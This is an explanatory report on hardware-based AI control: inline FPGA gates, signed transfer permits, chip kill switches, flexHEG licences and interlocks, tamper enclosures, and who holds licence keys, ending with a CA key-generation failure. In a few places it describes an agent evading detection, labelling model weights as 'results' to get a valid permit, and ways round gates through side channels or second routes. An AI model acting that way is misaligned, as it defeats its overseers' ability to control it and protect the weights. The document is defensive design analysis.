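Speed matters most for packets on the link, because the gate holds each one until it decides whether to let it through. A 32-byte private key takes less than 3 nanoseconds to send, so an alarm raised after the packet has left comes too late to protect the key. A language model couldn't do this job even if the delay were acceptable, because the link at full capacity carries the equivalent of about 3 billion tokens a second.

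The gate has more time to stop a large transfer. If it closes one second after a transfer exceeds its limit, another 12.5 gigabytes get out. That is 1.25% of the model, which is probably of little use to a thief.

The speed of matching hardly matters for an agent's commands. A model needs 1.5 seconds to write a command of 50 tokens, and a check that takes 5 milliseconds on an ordinary server adds about 0.3% to that. Using an FPGA to cut the check to 5 nanoseconds would make no noticeable difference. Isolation and guaranteed inspection are much more important. The agent must have no way to alter the server that does the checking, and no command should take effect without passing through it, so commands should wait if the server fails.

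### How a neural network fits on an FPGA

A small neural network on the FPGA can handle some checks that are too vague for a fixed pattern but too frequent for a language model. A neuron normally multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total. Doing thousands of multiplications at once takes up a lot of the chip, so designers simplify the network first.

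Quantisation means storing each number with a few bits. A 2-bit number has four possible values, 0 to 3. Suppose a neuron has three such inputs, *x*, *y* and *z*, and outputs 1 if 2*x* − *y* + *z* is at least 3. The inputs have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. After training, the designer works out the output for each combination and stores the 64 outputs in a table, which exactly fills one six-input LUT. For *x* = 1, *y* = 2 and *z* = 3, the total is 3, so that entry is 1. The chip then looks up the output instead of multiplying and adding.

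Each extra input bit doubles the size of a neuron's lookup table, so every neuron must have few inputs. *PixLUT* (Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin, 2026) describes an image classifier in which training selects between two and six inputs for each neuron from up to 720 candidates.

As in a pattern matcher, pipelining lets a new image enter the classifier every clock cycle. The classifier has up to 15 stages of about 5 nanoseconds each, so an image takes 59 to 75 nanoseconds to pass through, and the classifier finishes about 200 million images a second.

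Its accuracy falls quickly as the task gets harder, from 74.9% of images identified correctly with 10 kinds of object to 48.6% with 100, 27.2% with 200 and 11.1% with 1,000. Soegeng and colleagues cite a slower FPGA design that scored 90.9% on the 10-object test and took 29 microseconds. A gate could tolerate that delay with a buffer of only about 363 kilobytes. But the slower design handles 122,000 images a second, so a gate could use a network like it on only a small share of its traffic. *A Survey on LUT-based Deep Neural Networks Implemented in FPGAs* (2025) lists a much faster network of 20 LUTs that takes 0.6 nanoseconds and reached 71.1% accuracy on its benchmark.

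### Results from intrusion detection

The 6-nanosecond intrusion detector by O'Cuill and colleagues uses the same kind of lookup tables. A version that classified packets one at a time was 86.92% accurate on UNSW-NB15, a public data set of normal and malicious traffic. Summarising eight packets from each connection raised accuracy to 97.68%. Accuracy on a second data set, CICIDS2017, was 96.40%. The detector does not inspect packet contents, so it could flag an unusual connection but could not detect a planted string.

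Gao and colleagues tested their networks on the switch they had built. Each result took 1.2 microseconds on average, plus 1 to 3 microseconds to move data into and out of the switch. The networks scored 0.84 to 0.91 on a measure that combines the share of correct alarms with the share of targets found, where 1 is perfect. The switch carries far more traffic than the FPGA can classify, so it sends the FPGA a sample and relies on a simple decision tree until a better result is ready. An AI gate should instead hold suspicious data until that result is ready.

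Detectors like these will probably be less accurate on a network they haven't seen. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, explains that a single attack campaign produces many similar connections. A random split puts some of these in the training set and others in the test set, which makes the test too easy. Campos retested common models on campaigns absent from their training data, and also trained them on one data set and tested them on another. In one test on a different data set, 99.6% of the alarms were correct, but the model found only 23.5% of the attacks.

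*Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) describes this kind of failure as recurring in intrusion detection. O'Cuill and colleagues used two of the data sets that Campos examined, so their accuracy figures may be weak evidence of how accurate detection would be on an AI company's traffic.

### Results from particle physics

Particle physics offers better evidence about speed, because neural networks on FPGAs already make decisions in working experiments. At CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), collisions occur 40 million times a second. A system called a trigger selects which ones to keep. Its first stage runs on FPGAs and has a few microseconds to decide.

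The CMS experiment uses two neural networks there, AXOL1TL and CICADA, to look for unusual collisions. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) reports that they selected more than four billion collisions in 2024. A network in this position has about 100 nanoseconds and a small share of the chip, according to *Distilling Normalizing Flows for Real-Time Anomaly Detection at the LHC* (2026). One way to meet these limits is to train a small network to imitate a large one that wouldn't fit, as CMS did for CICADA. *DECADE* (2025) gives tighter time limits of 50 nanoseconds for AXOL1TL and 25 for GELATO, a similar trigger at the ATLAS experiment.

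More complex networks have exceeded their time limits. Haide, Neu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time graph neural networks on FPGAs for the Belle II electromagnetic calorimeter*, installed one at a collider in Japan. It kept up with 8 million inputs a second, but each input took 3.168 microseconds to pass through the whole system, and the limit was 1.221. The network took 2.052 microseconds, and preparing its inputs and outputs took another 1.116, which was most of the limit by itself. The system therefore ran alongside the existing trigger without making decisions. None of the designs in *Design and FPGA Implementation of WOMBAT* (2025) met their limit of 87.5 nanoseconds either. An AI company should ask a supplier for the time from a packet's arrival to the gate's response, since the network's own latency may be a small part of it.

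These speeds should carry over to an AI gate, because it would use similar chips and design methods. The detection rates are much less relevant. CMS trained its networks to flag collisions that differ from ordinary ones, but an unusual transfer, such as a new customer's first download, isn't necessarily harmful. A thief or an agent might also change its behaviour to avoid detection, which particles don't do.

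The trigger and an AI gate also differ in which mistakes are permanent. The trigger permanently loses any collision it rejects, as Vami points out, while an AI gate can't recall data it lets through. In CMS's later analysis of stored data, methods that looked for anything unusual were less sensitive than a search for one specific signal. The company should therefore write exact checks for everything it can specify and use anomaly detection only for the rest.

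### Ten harmful actions in a million

Suppose the company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it catches 9.9 harmful actions on average and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms are real.

Catching every harmful action would hardly change this. For half the alarms to be real, the company would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.001%. The detector by O'Cuill and colleagues wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless traffic in one data set and 0.06% in the other. A million actions would produce about 30,000 false alarms at the higher rate and 600 at the lower one, though the lower rate is uncertain because it is based on only two errors.

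Exact matching of long strings mostly avoids false alarms from chance matches. In random data on a full link, the 13 characters of "MODEL-WEIGHTS" would appear by chance about once in 50 trillion years. False alarms would instead come from people typing the phrase, perhaps in a manual, so a long random string would be a better choice.

The proportion of alarms that are real also depends on where the detector is. The 18 scanner fingerprints that Saeed and colleagues tested matched 0.03% of connection requests on a university department's link and 5.3% of those sent to a block of unused addresses, which receive little legitimate traffic.

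If a person spent five minutes on each alarm, the day's 1,010 alarms would take 84 hours, which is more than a day's work for ten full-time reviewers. A language model could do a first review. At 30 milliseconds per token, it could produce ten-token verdicts on all the alarms in about five minutes, not counting the time to read the evidence. If it kept 99% of the real alarms and dismissed 99% of the false ones, about 10 of each would remain, which is less than two hours' work for a person. This assumes that the two stages make different mistakes, since the second adds little if both rely on the same misleading file label.

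The LHC experiments also filter in stages. The first stage at CMS cuts 40 million collisions a second to 100,000, deciding on each within 3.8 microseconds, according to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025). Slower software then examines what is left. At ATLAS, GELATO has one network on FPGAs and another in software that rechecks the first one's selections. ATLAS was running the first at 1 selection a second against a target of 500, and the second at 0.1 against a target of 10, as Giacalone reported in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (2026).

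The company also has to decide what happens to a flagged action before anyone reviews it. If the gate blocked everything the first classifier flagged, it would stop about 100 harmless actions for every harmful one. Blocking them all makes sense only if a harmful action does more than 100 times as much damage as a wrongful block. Theft of the weights would easily meet this condition, but an agent emailing the wrong colleague probably wouldn't. Frequent wrongful blocks would also give staff a reason to switch the gate off.

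Holding an action for review is often less disruptive than blocking it. The gate could immediately block exact matches and transfers without a valid permit, hold other flagged transfers until the second stage finishes, and let minor actions through but log them for later audit. Some actions can't safely wait, such as an agent's repair of a failing system, so the company would need to decide in advance which ones to exempt from holds.

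### Melchior's hardware enforcer

In 2026, Melchior, of Al Ain University, proposed hardware that constrains AI agents in a paper posted on the research repository Zenodo. One part of the device checks each action against set limits, and another counts the resources an agent uses. A DFA searches communications for prohibited patterns. The device also has a kill switch and a "deadman's switch", which requires regular cryptographic proofs that the system is still running.

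The abstract specifies action checks in under 5 nanoseconds at 200 MHz, 10,000 patterns, 16,384 agents at once, and a kill switch that works in under 1 microsecond. It gives no measurements to support these design figures.

Some of these figures are plausible. At 200 MHz, one clock cycle lasts 5 nanoseconds, which may be enough time to compare a few numbers with their limits. The header checks by Saeed and colleagues took two cycles, and Pigasus already handles this many patterns with help from a CPU. Searching a whole message must take longer, because a DFA that reads one byte per cycle needs 5 microseconds for 1,000 bytes.

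The kill switch may also be slower than specified if it has to check who sent the command. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton thesis, describes a design that needs about 1,376 cycles to authenticate one command, which would take 6.9 microseconds at 200 MHz. A command from inside the device might not need this step.

The difference is unimportant for AI agents. At one check per cycle, the device could check about 12,000 actions a second for each of its 16,384 agents, while a model produces only about 33 tokens a second. The deadman's switch affects the outcome much more. Melchior specifies a time-out between 100 milliseconds and 60 seconds. If no other check detects a theft and the gate closes only when the time-out expires, 1.25 gigabytes could leave the cluster at the shortest setting and 750 gigabytes, or three quarters of the model, at the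 longest.

Melchior also claims that no software on the agent or its host can disable, delay or circumvent the enforcement. Preventing software from disabling it is a realistic goal, because a program on the host can't switch the device off if the host has no connection to the device's rules, bitstream or reset controls. But somebody has to load and update the 10,000 patterns, and the claim fails if a compromised host can take part.

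The claim about circumvention is too strong. The device, like the gate, can check only what passes through it, so a second route to the network would bypass it. It also needs an accurate account of each action, and if the host's software supplies that account, the verdict is only as reliable as that software. Even with an accurate account, an agent can do harm within its limits. The agent in the earlier example labelled part of the model "results" and requested a permit, and its request was valid in every respect that a fixed rule could check.

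Researchers could test part of the claim by building the device, giving a team administrator rights on the host, and seeing whether the team can change the rules or delay a verdict. Testing for circumvention would be harder, because the researchers would first have to list the harmful actions the device should stop, and many of those have no fixed pattern.

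## Licences, inline gates and off switches for AI chips

The company may need ten minutes to approve a transfer, but the gate has only a few nanoseconds for each packet. The HSM can therefore do its part in advance by signing a permit that sets the limits. The FPGA checks the signature once and then applies the limits at full speed. An AI chip can work the same way, with a licence instead of a permit and a circuit inside the chip instead of a gate on the cable.

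### One permit from request to expiry

Suppose that at 2 pm a job on the cluster has results to send to a customer.

1. The server asks the gate for a nonce. The gate generates a random 128-bit number, adds it to a list of nonces it is waiting for, and returns it.

2. The server sends the nonce to the HSM with its request. The HSM checks the request against the company's rules and signs a permit. The permit names the gate, the job and the customer's address, sets a limit of 50 gigabytes and an expiry time of 6 pm, and includes the nonce.

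3. The gate checks the signature, its own name and the nonce. If all three are right, it removes the nonce from its list and enters the address, the limit and the expiry time in a table.

4. For each packet, the gate looks up the address and subtracts the packet's size from the remaining bytes.

5. When the bytes run out or 6 pm arrives, the gate deletes the entry and blocks further packets.

Checking a signature might take the FPGA a millisecond, and almost 150,000 of the smallest packets can arrive in that time. The gate therefore checks the signature only once per permit. A 50-gigabyte permit covers about 33 million full-size packets, and each packet needs only a lookup and a subtraction. The customer's data never passes through the HSM.

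If the server presents the same permit again at 4 pm, the gate rejects it because the nonce is no longer on the list. The nonce also prevents an operator from sending 49 gigabytes, unplugging the gate to wipe its table, and loading the same permit again with a full allowance. A restarted gate has an empty nonce list, so it rejects every old permit.

The expiry time is only as reliable as the gate's clock. If the gate took the time from a server, an intruder could stop that time from advancing, and the permit would never expire. The HSM could instead give the permit a lifetime of four hours from when the gate issued the nonce, which the gate could measure by counting its own clock cycles. At 200 MHz, four hours is 2.88 trillion cycles, which fits in a 42-bit counter. Someone with physical possession of the gate might still be able to slow its clock.

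A permit limits only the bytes that the gate counts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway for the same position that also deals with hidden data, by overwriting header fields that the sender can choose freely and evening out packet timing. One such field, TCP's initial sequence number, has 32 bits, so a million connections could carry 4 megabytes of stolen data without adding a byte to the count. That is a tiny part of a model but enough for 125,000 private keys.

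### Stopping or continuing when a controller fails

If the HSM loses its network connection, the gate keeps applying the permits it has already accepted, and new transfers have to wait. The most data that can leave is the sum of the remaining limits in the table. Ten unused permits would let half of a one-terabyte model out, which is another reason to cap that sum.

A system that stops when its controller fails is fail-closed, and one that continues is fail-open. Many inline network devices are fail-open. When they lose power, a relay joins the two cables so the network stays up.

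| Fault | Fail-closed | Fail-open |
|---|---|---|
| The HSM stops answering | Accepted permits run out and new transfers wait | Transfers continue without permits |
| The FPGA loses power | All outside traffic stops | Traffic passes without inspection or a record |
| A chip loses contact with its licensing authority | The chip stops when its licence runs out | The chip runs indefinitely |

Attackers can cause each of these faults deliberately, sometimes just by pulling out a cable. A fault removes the control in a fail-open system but only causes an outage in a fail-closed one. An AI control system should therefore normally fail closed.

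The company loses work when the HSM is down, but it can limit the loss. An HSM that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If a spare fails independently, both are down together for about 32 seconds a year. The real figure would be higher, because the two might share a power supply or a software bug. Permits that last longer than a typical repair also help, because transfers in progress can continue.

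Stopping the model can be dangerous if, for example, a hospital relies on it. The company could give the gate a small emergency allowance that needs no permit, such as 1 gigabyte a day to a fixed list of addresses. At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte model would take 1,000 days.

### An off switch inside the chip

Closing the gate leaves the chips behind it running. The chips' owner could block a stop command, just as an attacker could block one at the gate. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that a licence that expires is the only reliable kind of remote off switch.

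*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building such licences into the chip's circuits. The chip would contain thousands of small "security blocks" that work independently.

1. The block generates a random nonce, and the chip's owner passes it to the licensing authority.

2. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with its private key.

3. The block checks the licence with a public key that the manufacturer has built into the circuit. If the signature and nonce are right, it adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.

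4. The allowance falls by one with each operation that the block permits. At zero, the block stops the part of the chip it controls.

The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a stolen chip is useless once it loses power. For a block that handles a billion operations a second, a day's licence would add 86.4 trillion operations to the allowance.

Each block controls something small but essential, such as a switch that sends data left if the first bit of an address is 0 and right if it is 1. A chip with a few dead switches produces wrong results, so an attacker has to defeat thousands of blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie points out that this reverses the usual problem in computer security, where an attacker needs to find only one weakness. The design works only if every useful route through the chip passes through several blocks, which auditors would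 have to confirm from the chip's layout.

The blocks take up little space. A compact circuit for checking ECDSA signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, and Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for a whole block. Ten thousand blocks would then need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

An old licence would work again only if a block repeated an earlier nonce. Petrie divides the number of past licences by 2^128 and puts the chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches any of them at about 10^-25. The paper assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences a day per block for five years. These inputs give 3.65 × 10^12 licences, not the printed 36 × 10^12, and a chance of about 10^-26. With 10,000 blocks per chip, the chance would be about 10^-25. At that rate, an attacker who could draw a billion nonces a second would need about 300 million years to find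 a match, provided that the random number generator works properly.

Petrie therefore suggests adding some blocks that don't depend on random numbers. Such a block would combine its serial number with a count of the licences it has used and record each use by permanently changing one bit of memory. Five years of daily licences would need about 2,000 bits.

Other blocks could avoid cryptography. The authority and the block would share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence would have to include the 50 bits selected by the nonce. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper could know half of the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 in the next licence, which Petrie estimates would take a year at one guess a second. An attacker could shorten this by requesting a new nonce before every guess, because some nonces would select mostly bits that the attacker already knew. A correct guess would then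 take about 1.8 million attempts on average, or 41 days at two seconds per attempt. Each success would unlock one block until its next licence was due, so these blocks are better as a supplement than as the main defence.

The design also creates a lot of traffic. With 10,000 blocks per chip and two licences a day, a cluster of 100,000 chips would send 32 gigabytes of nonces daily, and nobody can tell a random nonce from a piece of an encrypted file. Petrie acknowledges the output could worry operators of isolated data centres, though the paper's figure of about 10 kilobytes per chip fits 1,000 blocks better than 10,000. The authority would also have to produce about 23,000 signatures a second. A Merkle tree would solve both problems by combining each chip's nonces into one 32-byte root for the authority to sign, which would cut the cluster's daily output to 6.4 megabytes.

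Unused allowance could also build up on some chips, so an owner who planned to break an agreement might keep collecting licences for idle chips and use them after the authority stopped issuing new ones. Capping the allowance at a few days' work would prevent this.

Forzani's kill switch takes up less than a millionth of a GPU's area and checks each command in 1,376 cycles. It disables the chip only when it receives a command to do so, so it suits an owner who wants to stop a misbehaving model better than an authority that wants to stop the owner.

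### How flexHEG checks what a chip does

A licence can't distinguish between permitted and forbidden work on the same chip. To do that, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) would add a second processor, which Petrie and Aarne call the guarantee processor. It would check the chip's work against a set of rules and could block anything that broke them.

The guarantee processor could be an FPGA or an ordinary processor. Petrie and Aarne like FPGAs because anyone can audit a published configuration, and an FPGA's regular structure may make physical inspection easier. They would also like the guarantee processor to be powerful enough to repeat a sample of the AI chip's calculations. Matching the speed of one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip would be enough.

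The *interlock* is a component on the AI chip's data path that all data and instructions must pass through. It does for each chip what the gate does for the whole cluster. Because it does not depend on the chip's internal design, the same interlock design can work with chips from different manufacturers.

The interlock has to be much faster than the gate. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring GPUs over NVLink, and 128 over PCIe, the standard connection to the rest of the server. The gate in the running example handles 12.5 gigabytes a second. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour putting the interlock in the network card, which handles about 100 gigabytes a second and is easier to replace than the chip. But traffic between neighbouring GPUs doesn't pass through this card. The card could read the GPUs' memory directly, but a sophisticated operator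 might be able to falsify what it reads.

The interlock can also encrypt data before it leaves the protected area. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost as a share of the H100's own arithmetic. They allow 75 operations per byte for AES-256-GCM, a standard method that encrypts data and reveals any alteration. An H100 can do 1.98 × 10^15 simple integer operations a second, so encrypting all its NVLink traffic would take

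900 × 10^9 × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15) = 3.4%

of its arithmetic, which they round to 3%. For PCIe, 128 gigabytes a second gives 0.5%. The formula printed for PCIe mistakenly uses the memory's 3,000 gigabytes a second, which would give 11%, but the printed answer of 0.5% is right. A dedicated encryption circuit would leave the chip's arithmetic units free.

Because the guarantee processors control encryption, they can restrict which chips work together. Each one shares its encryption key only with approved partners, so other chips can't read its data. A regulator could, for example, require approval for every cluster above a certain size.

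#### Counting operations across many chips

Suppose a rule limits any training run to 10^26 operations. Each interlock counts the operations on its own chip and attaches the count to the data it sends. A single running total would count some work twice. For example, chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends the data back with a total of 3,000. Adding that to A's own 2,000 gives 5,000, although the chips did only 3,000.

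Each interlock therefore keeps a separate entry for every chip that contributed, here 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, and updates an entry only when a higher count arrives. Petrie and Aarne calculate that the list for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data these chips normally exchange.

A developer could try to cheat by stopping at the limit, saving the model, and loading it again as "new" data with a count of zero. To slow this down, the interlock could hold unexplained data for three months before letting it in. Reaching 10^27 operations would then take about two and a half years. Auditors could let genuine training data in sooner by inspecting it and signing its hash.

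#### Updating the rules

Rules for AI will need updates, but an owner who could update them alone could also remove them. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor accept an update only with valid signatures from a set number of named parties, as in the 3-of-5 scheme for the company's HSM. Those parties can keep their private keys in HSMs. An update could also change who must sign the next one.

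An owner might refuse to install a stricter set of rules. Licences can prevent this by requiring a minimum version of the rules. If the new licence requires version 7, a chip with version 6 stops when its old licence expires and starts again only after the update.

Proposals differ on how long a licence should last. Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025), who originated the concept, suggests updates about every 10 minutes so that authorities can respond to an AI emergency. If licences expired as quickly, an 11-minute network fault could stop a data centre. Petrie suggests days for embedded off switches, with satellite links or hand-carried storage as a backup. A few days seems a reasonable compromise for ordinary use, but waiting for a licence to expire would be far too slow to stop a model that was already causing harm, so the data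 centre also needs a gate and a power switch.

Dalrymple also wants flexHEG to work with a data diode, a link that physically allows data in but not out, so that the safety system can't become an escape route. Random nonces don't meet this requirement because they have to leave the chip. Petrie's blocks with a licence counter would meet it, because the authority can predict the next number and sign it without receiving anything from the chip.

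### Enclosures for chips that produce over a kilowatt

An operator who could reach the wires between the interlock and the chip could bypass the interlock, so both need to be inside a protective enclosure. HSMs have had such enclosures for decades, but an HSM produces little heat. Nvidia's B200 produces up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, and would quickly overheat in a sealed box.

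Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to cool a protected chip. A thin protective layer that conducts heat very well could sit between the chip and its cooling plate. In a larger enclosure, air could pass through metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path for a probe, while a radio sensor checks the foam's shape. Liquid cooling could use a closed loop inside the enclosure that transfers heat to a second loop outside, so no coolant would cross the boundary.

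An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to design than one around each chip, but it needs opening more often. Meta's Llama 3 training run used 16,000 H100s and had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. If that share applied to all 466, each GPU would have a hardware problem about once in six and a half years, and a sealed rack of 72 would have one about every 33 days. Many such faults probably need only a restart, but opening the rack even a few times a year would give an attacker regular opportunities.

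A manufacturer could instead include spare chips and never open the enclosure. This works well if any chip can take over from any other, as in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, which connect every GPU through central switches. It is harder in Google's clusters, where chips pass data through their neighbours and one failure disrupts the routes.

Erasing the keys when the enclosure detects an intrusion is enough to protect a secret model, but not to make an owner follow the rules. Petrie and Aarne suggest three ways to disable the chip permanently.

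- Capacitors could send a damaging voltage through the chip. Manufacturers could add these to existing designs.
- Thousands or millions of one-time switches inside the chip could change permanently and leave it unusable. The chip's designer would have to include them from the start.
- A reactive material on the chip's surface could burn out important parts. This is the most experimental option.

A false alarm would then destroy working hardware. If 1% of enclosures had a false alarm each year, a data centre would lose nearly 5% of its chips over five years. Petrie and Aarne consider a cost increase of 1% to 2% tolerable in ordinary use, and 5% if regulations require it, so false alarms alone could account for nearly all of the higher limit. At 0.1% a year, the loss would be about 0.5%. Manufacturers would have to show that the rate is this low in hot, vibrating server racks before many owners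 would accept permanent disablement.

Petrie and colleagues would keep the alarm and its response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger the destruction remotely. Otherwise, an intruder who took over the guarantee processor might be able to destroy every chip in a data centre at once.

### What had been built by late 2026

No complete flexHEG device seems to have existed by late 2026, but several of its parts did.

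Encryption has made the most progress. At the CES trade show in 2026, Nvidia announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every connection between these chips, including NVLink. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne reported only that Nvidia had suggested NVLink encryption might be possible in its next generation.

A mechanism similar to a licence was also in use. Customers of NVIDIA's confidential computing can withhold a model's decryption key until the machine passes attestation, but unlike a licence check, this usually happens only once, at start-up.

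Physical enclosures for AI hardware were further behind. TamperSec, which develops them, advertised for an electronic engineer and an embedded systems engineer, which suggests that design work was still under way. In April 2026 Cankaya and colleagues still listed its enclosures among proposed solutions. The H100 is certified to FIPS 140-3 only at Level 2, according to Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*. In April 2025 four devices, all from IBM or Private Machines, had the top rating, Level 4. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) asks for much more than Level 2. It would require AI chips to run only authorised, signed code and to protect the most sensitive models even during a physical attack.

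Researchers had also built or simulated individual parts. Petrie and Aarne mention an early flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use in fine detail. The prototype can help to identify the type of work but doesn't control the chip's data. Wang et al. (2025) built ccAI, a prototype that protects AI workloads by processing data packets on the PCIe connection, which is close to what an interlock does. Forzani implemented the kill switch in circuit descriptions of two GPUs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, and confirmed that it rejected replayed commands. Petrie's embedded off switch was a paper design. Cankaya and colleagues described their gateway as "conceptual for now", though they expected a small team to build a demonstration in a few months.

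That gateway could probably be ready first, because it uses standard parts and leaves the chips unchanged. Like any gate, it works only if it intercepts all or almost all communication, as MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) emphasises.

A full flexHEG system would take longer. IFP, a US think tank, called for a three-year programme costing around $30 million just to reach a mature prototype. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add flexHEG to their main chip designs, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, this would happen between 2030 and 2034. Adding parts to existing servers could be quicker, but would need help from chip designers or data centre operators.

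### Who controls the licence key

An authority that issues licences can shut down a chip by not issuing a new licence when the old one expires. A government could use this power against a rival country or a company that had criticised it, and the chip's owner might never receive an order to challenge in court. Petrie and colleagues accept that a worldwide system of this kind would have "significant potential for abuse".

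Chip buyers already worry about hidden off switches. In December 2025, when Nvidia introduced software that tracks the location of its data centre GPUs, it said that the service contained no kill switch, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025). But a location rule can become an off switch. If a chip runs only when it can exchange messages with a trusted server nearby, whoever controls the server can stop the chip by ignoring its messages. Petrie and colleagues suggest anonymous messages and servers run by several countries, so that no one operator could single out a target.

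Their main answer to abuse is to require signatures from several governments. But if a licence expires, governments can also cause a shutdown by refusing to sign a new one. If a licence needs *k* of *n* signatures, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals are enough. The table shows this for seven governments.

| Signatures needed | Governments that can together shut the chips down | Governments that can together license a forbidden project |
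|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 of 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 of 7 | 1 | 7 |

No row protects fully against both kinds of abuse. Requiring all seven signatures lets any one government shut down everybody's chips. Requiring four of seven treats the two risks equally. An agreement could also require more signatures to change the rules than to renew a licence under the existing ones, which would make it harder for a small group to impose new restrictions.

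Another answer is a baseline ruleset, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights. A chip without a valid licence would keep a limited set of functions that no authority could remove, which might include working in small clusters or running certain approved models. This would protect a hospital or a small business from a political shutdown. But Petrie and Aarne warn that a generous baseline leaves little to govern, while a strict one is almost the same as having none. Nobody could force owners to install a correction, so a mistake in the baseline could become a permanent loophole.

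Dalrymple would go further and let the authorities permanently give up certain powers, such as secret surveillance. All policies that restrict a chip would be public, and there would be no hidden way to shut it down. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could enforce such limits. Somebody would have to define "surveillance" or "backdoor" precisely enough for a program to recognise either in any future update, and that program could never change.

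The safest option for owners is to use flexHEG only to verify what chips have done. Petrie and colleagues argue that this gives states no new coercive power. It also provides no off switch, so it suits an agreement between countries that expect to comply and want to prove it. Petrie and colleagues also argue that governments convinced of a nuclear-scale danger from AI would impose some kind of oversight anyway, and that flexHEG could make it more private and accountable. That may be true, but a hardware licence would also make coercion much easier than sending inspectors or police, and a later government could inherit the system without sharing its founders' aims.

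Theft or loss of the key would be just as serious as abuse. A thief could issue unlimited licences, and if every copy of the key were lost, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie recommends HSMs, quorums, backups in different places, and separate keys for different batches of chips. The company in the running example can replace a stolen permit key by giving its gate a new public key. The embedded off switch's public key can't be replaced, because it is part of the circuit. The manufacturer could build in five public keys from independent authorities and have each block require valid signatures from any three. The chips would then keep working if two keys were lost, and a thief would have to steal three.

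## When algorithms, key generation or module software fail

An attacker can obtain or misuse a private key without setting off the module's tamper alarm. Every gate and every licensed chip holds a public key, and the system depends on how hard it is to compute the private key from it. That computation becomes easy if the module picked a guessable number, or if somebody finds a faster method of attacking the elliptic curve. A caller who can't compute the key may still be able to copy or misuse it through the module's own commands.

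### Eight keys of one byte each

A certificate authority (CA) signs certificates so that browsers can check which website they have reached. It keeps its root keys locked away and uses them to certify intermediate keys, which it uses for everyday signing. On 17 October 2026, a researcher calling himself Wayne told browser makers that he had eight intermediate private keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian CA. As proof, he signed the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with all eight, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026).

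The keys were for P-384, a larger curve than P-256, so each private key should have been a random 384-bit (48-byte) number. But each of the eight fitted into a single byte, as Hanno Böck (2026) explains in *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key*. One was 4, and others were 56 and 115, according to Greig (2026) in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*. If the private key *d* is 4, the public key is 4*G*. Anyone with the certificate can compute *G*, 2*G*, 3*G* and so on until one matches, which takes at most 255 attempts. The researchers needed less than a second, as Otto (2026) reported in *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys*.

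According to *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates* (Kumar, 2026), six of the keys could certify websites and two could certify software publishers. An attacker could therefore have impersonated any website or made malicious software look genuine. Some reports called the certificates roots, but eMudhra (2026) and the browser makers describe them as intermediates.

Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Chrome blocked them the same day, and Apple and Microsoft followed within three days. Apple did not fix the command-line tools on Macs until 9 November, and programs that never check for revoked certificates could keep trusting the keys until 2040. eMudhra said it knew of no misuse. It left the global website-certificate business, which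 Greig reports was about 1% of its revenue.

### What went wrong at the ceremony

eMudhra created the keys at a ceremony on 30 April 2025, using HSMs certified to FIPS 140-2 Level 3. OpenNET's *Проблемные корневые сертификаты eMudhra были сгенерированы в HSM и прошли независимый аудит* (2026) reported this from a company statement. The keys then passed two independent audits, and nobody noticed the fault for almost 18 months.

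*Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* (Hochstein, 2026) collects the company's early explanations. eMudhra planned to export the CA keys to data centres in the US and Europe, so it added a rehearsal to its usual procedure. A script generated each key in the HSM, wrapped it, unwrapped it and imported it again. For each CA, the HSM then held two objects with the same label, the sound original key and a re-imported key that had lost almost all its randomness. eMudhra mistakenly used its root to certify the re-imported keys.

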